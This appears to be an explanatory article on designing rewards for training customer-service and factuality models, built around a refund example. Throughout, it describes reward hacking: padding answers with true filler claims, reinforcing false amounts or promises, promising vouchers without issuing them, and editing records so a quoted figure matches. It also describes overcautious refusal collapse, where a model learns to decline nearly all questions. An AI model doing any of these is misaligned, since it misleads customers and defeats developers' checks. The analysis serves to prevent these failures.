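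The team's own scores are also all positive, so if a program simply adds them up, every extra word raises the total. The correct refund reply would get 88 points for its 11 tokens, and the version with 810 dollars would get 81. Adding "Thank you." to the wrong version would raise its score to 105. Ramos and colleagues limit the size of each training update, which they say reduces this bias. In translation the source text also limits length, but an assistant's replies have no such limit.

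Rewarding a translation model for single words gave better results on most automatic scores than rewarding it for whole sentences. From English to German, the model Tower scored 74.66 on COMET with word-level rewards and 72.73 with sentence-level rewards. COMET and XCOMET are closely related, so human ratings are better evidence. Two professional translators rated the two methods about equally on 200 short translations. On a newer set with longer texts, word-level training averaged 82.6 out of 100, 2.3 points higher than sentence-level training. Neither comparison counted wrong numbers separately.

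The system can learn only from errors that the detector finds. XCOMET missed more than half of the errors that people marked in recent translations, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that two language-model evaluators found only 39.6 and 42.9 per cent of severe errors. If a detector misses 60 per cent of wrong amounts at random, a developer can compensate by multiplying the penalty by 2.5. That won't help if the detector always misses the same kind of error, such as two swapped digits, because the wrong amount then receives the full reward for correct text.

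*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) applies severity to image captions. A judge lists the differences between a new caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and grades the errors. In one version, the reward is

1 − (total severity of errors / (highest severity × number of differences))

Harmless differences dilute the penalty for a serious error, so one error of the highest severity among ten differences leaves a reward of 0.9. Even so, *ClaimDiff-RL* has an advantage over asking the judge for one overall score. Captioning models trained on overall scores made fewer false statements largely by writing shorter captions and leaving out more facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* avoids much of this shortening and omission, and also penalises vague wording such as "A or B".

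### Counting true claims

To reward factual accuracy in longer answers, developers often split each answer into claims and search for evidence. In a method called FactGRPO, the main part of the reward is

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims and S the number that the evidence supports. The correct refund reply makes two claims, the amount and the date. An assistant could add true but irrelevant claims, such as the year the shop opened.

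| Reply | Supported claims | All claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Wrong price | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Wrong price and 4 true asides | 5 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Wrong price and 20 true asides | 21 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Correct price and 20 true asides | 22 | 22 | 0.96 |

With four asides added, a reply with the wrong price scores higher than the plain, correct reply. Correcting one claim raises the reward by 1/(1 + T), whether the claim is the refund amount or the shop's opening year.

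*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested FactGRPO and four other methods in October 2026. True but irrelevant statements, which the paper calls filler claims, earned the same reward as relevant ones. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. The full reward formula includes a term for relevance, but training the model with and without it produced no measurable difference.

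The same study gives only weak evidence that FactGRPO's training caused the filler. About 36 per cent of the trained model's biographies contained some, which was at the low end for methods that gave long answers, and the model made slightly fewer claims than the untrained one. The researchers also ran only about a tenth of the original training. They established that the loophole exists, but showing how far a model exploits it would take a longer run.

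Filler also inflates test results. When a language model removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and 11 to 15 for general questions. These drops are upper limits, because in a human check only 55 per cent of the removed claims were irrelevant. With or without the filter, none of the five methods clearly made the base model they shared more factual, apart from one small gain and one result that came from very short answers.

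*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a stricter reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. Correct asides then can't make up for a wrong price, but the reward penalises a wrong opening year as heavily as a wrong refund, and the assistant can most safely avoid a penalty by saying very little.

The check can also miss differences between numbers. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, saves time by reusing earlier verdicts for claims with similar embeddings. The paper acknowledges that this may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent, and it adds a correction. A program that checks refunds this way might approve $810 because it had already approved $180, so it should compare amounts exactly.

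### Rewarding the completed task

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. An agent earned a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't. During training, the researchers dropped τ-bench's check for required text in the replies because it made it harder for the agents to learn to use tools correctly. The reward therefore no longer depended on what the agent told the customer.

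The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. MUA-RL uses eight. If an attempt earns r, its advantage is

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of eight attempts enter the correct refund of 180 dollars and the other two enter nothing, but two of the six tell the customer to expect 810 dollars. All six count as successes and have an advantage of 0.58, while the two failures have −1.73, so training reinforces the false amount as strongly as the true one. If all eight attempts enter the correct refund, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from them even if it tells the customer 810 dollars every time.

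The reward is neutral between true and false statements only if they don't affect the task. Suppose a refund needs the customer's confirmation, and customers confirm sooner when the agent falsely promises a free order. Conversations with that promise will succeed more often, and the agent will learn to make it. Zhao and colleagues did not measure false promises, so this is a prediction.

Their training raised the largest model's success rate from 47.6 to 72.6 per cent on τ-bench's retail tasks and from 18.5 to 46.5 per cent on its airline tasks. The training data contained as many airline tasks as the original τ-bench, so the model had probably trained on the test tasks. The telecom tasks of τ²-bench are a fairer measure because the training on rewards included no telecom tasks. Success on these fell from 24.8 to 19.3 per cent after an initial round of learning from examples, then rose to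 28.3 per cent after the training on rewards.

### OlaBench and OlaMind

In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), Gao, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance tried to make rewards cover more of what an assistant says. They present a test called OlaBench and a training method called OlaMind. OlaBench tests separately for hallucination and business risks, with 1,000 items for each. Of the risk items, 138 test for overcommitting, or promising more than the company can guarantee. In the running example, the figure of 810 dollars would be a hallucination and the invented free order would be an overcommitment.

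OlaMind first learns from examples based on the work of expert staff. In a first round of reward training, judge models reward dialogue quality, policy compliance and correct tool use. The researchers then use the resulting model to produce better examples, train a fresh model on them, and begin a second round that also penalises risk and hallucination. These are the results for one of their three base models.

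| Stage | Dialogue quality, from 1 to 5 | Replies with a business risk | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.28 | 31.1% | 23.7% |
| Expert examples | 3.81 | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| First reward training | 4.25 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| New examples | 3.85 | 16.6% | 38.6% |
| Second reward training | 4.03 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

The model with the best dialogue quality hallucinated far more than the original. The researchers blame excessive exploration in the first round of reward training, but the hallucination rate had already jumped when the model learned from expert examples, and the first reward round lowered it slightly. A reward for service quality evidently did not undo the increase. When the researchers left the hallucination penalty out of the second round, the hallucination rate was 32.7 per cent instead of 19.7. Leaving out the risk penalty raised the risk rate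 to 16.2 per cent but hardly changed the hallucination rate, which supports treating the two separately.

The final figures may overstate how well the method works, since the second round used the same kind of hallucination detection as the test. The hallucination judge agreed with human experts in 82.6 per cent of cases, and the risk judge in 91.7 per cent. The reward subtracts a fixed 3 points for a hallucination, whether the reply is wrong by 5 dollars or 5,000.

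ByteDance randomly assigned live users to OlaMind or its existing assistant. In community support, OlaMind raised the share of sessions that users marked as resolved by 28.92 per cent and reduced transfers to staff by 6.08 per cent. For questions about livestreams, it raised resolution by 18.42 per cent and reduced transfers by 7.12 per cent. The early version, trained only on examples, also raised resolution, by 11.79 per cent in community support and 8.10 per cent for livestreams, but versions trained this way hallucinated on at least 43.9 per cent of the difficult test items. Users can mark a session as resolved before they discover that the answer was false. Daily checks by staff are more informative, and found hallucinations in fewer than 10 per cent of the final version's live dialogues and business risks in fewer than 0.05 per cent.

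### Combining the signals

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for the correctness of each sentence to a preference score for the whole answer. It tests this method on 94 difficult questions from a search engine.

| Reward | Fully correct answers | Correct sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48 | 88.8% |
| Preference | 53 | 86.7% |
| Correctness | 50 | 88.8% |
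| Both | 59 | 91.6% |

The combination also produced the answers that GPT-4.1 rated most useful. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a preference term need not reduce accuracy if something else rewards correct statements. The correctness model had an F1 of only 0.34 for finding incorrect sentences.

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the delivery company Meituan trained assistants to handle complaints about food orders. The reward combines a simulated customer's satisfaction with a judge's score for each turn. To account for cost, it also subtracts a penalty when the assistant gives a voucher. A controller raises the penalty when the share of conversations with a voucher exceeds a 30 per cent target and lowers it when the share falls below that target.

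Without the penalty, a small model gave vouchers in 38.8 per cent of conversations, and satisfaction was 2.60 out of 5. A fixed penalty reduced these figures to 24.6 per cent and 2.52. With the controller, they were 30.8 per cent and 2.74. However, the penalty applies only to vouchers the assistant issues, so an assistant could save its budget by promising vouchers without issuing them, unless the judge notices.

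Developers often choose the size of such reward terms for convenience. *RL-ADA* (2026), on training assistants for businesses, bases its reward values on early observations of training stability. It leaves each operator to adjust them, for example to reflect the cost of passing a customer to staff.

### A reward for the refund reply

For the refund assistant, money can serve as the common unit:

R = 5A − L + P

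A is 1 if the reply gives the right amount and date and the assistant has entered the refund, and 0 otherwise. The 5 is the cost in dollars of having an employee handle the request. L is the loss in dollars from false statements, unauthorised promises and wrong or missing entries. P is the estimated probability that raters would prefer the reply to a fixed comparison reply, so it adds at most one dollar. The losses and preferences below are invented, assuming that someone loses the full amount of each error.

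| Reply and action | A | L | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply, refund entered | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Correct paraphrase, refund entered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Polished reply with 810 dollars, refund of 180 entered | 0 | 630 | 0.9 | −629.1 |
| Correct reply, nothing entered | 0 | 180 | 0.4 | −179.6 |
| Correct reply with a free next order, refund entered | 1 | 40 | 0.9 | −34.1 |
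| Refusal to give an amount, request passed to staff | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Correct replies rank first, even if raters overlook a wrong amount in a polished reply and prefer it.

Refusing is the most serious loophole. Leaving P aside, an assistant that quotes the right amount with probability q has an expected reward of 5q − 630(1 − q) for quoting and zero for refusing, so it should quote only if q is above 99.2 per cent. Refusing below that threshold is reasonable for an assistant that can't do better, since a 1 per cent error rate costs 6.30 dollars per reply and an employee costs 5. But an assistant that is still learning to read the record will start well below 99.2 per cent, and if it learns to refuse at that stage, it will stop practising.

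GRPO makes this worse. Suppose that, of eight attempts, six are the plain correct reply, one is the refusal and one is the polished reply with 810 dollars. The single huge penalty lowers the average so much that the refusal has an advantage of 0.36, almost as high as the 0.38 for a correct reply, so training encourages both.

Such a collapse occurred with KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so declining earns more on average than answering whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. In four of the researchers' training runs, the model ended up declining at least 96 per cent of questions. A fifth run, which began with supervised examples and used a lower learning rate, avoided this. The model that KnowRL's developers published declined 93 per cent of 500 test questions, up from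 10.2 per cent before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues still measured a rise in its accuracy on these questions, from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent, because the developers' formula leaves out declined questions.

A temporary cap on L reduces the danger. If no reply can lose more than 20 dollars, quoting has a higher expected reward than refusing once the assistant is right more than 80 per cent of the time. In the group of eight, the refusal's advantage falls to −0.14, while a correct reply's is 0.46. The cap also penalises a 20-dollar error as heavily as a 5,000-dollar one, so the developer should raise it as accuracy improves and use the full losses when deciding whether to release the assistant. The assistant should first have supervised practice in reading the record.

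An assistant could also avoid a definite answer by writing "Your refund will be 180 or 810 dollars." A program that only searches for "180" would accept this, so A has to require a single amount. If the assistant can edit the record, it might change the refund to 810 dollars and then quote that figure accurately. The program should compare the reply with a protected copy of the record from before the conversation.

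L must include the customer's losses as well as the firm's. Otherwise, telling a customer to expect 18 dollars instead of 180 adds nothing to L, and the reward does not discourage errors that favour the firm.

Promises are harder to check than amounts. In the table, the free order raises P by 0.5 and costs 40 dollars, so if a checker catches even 2 per cent of such promises at random, making them lowers the reward on average. But if the checker always misses one wording, such as "we'll take care of your next order", that wording adds 0.5 to the reward every time, and the assistant will learn to use it. During training, staff need to read samples of the replies with the highest rewards and add any promise they find to the checker.
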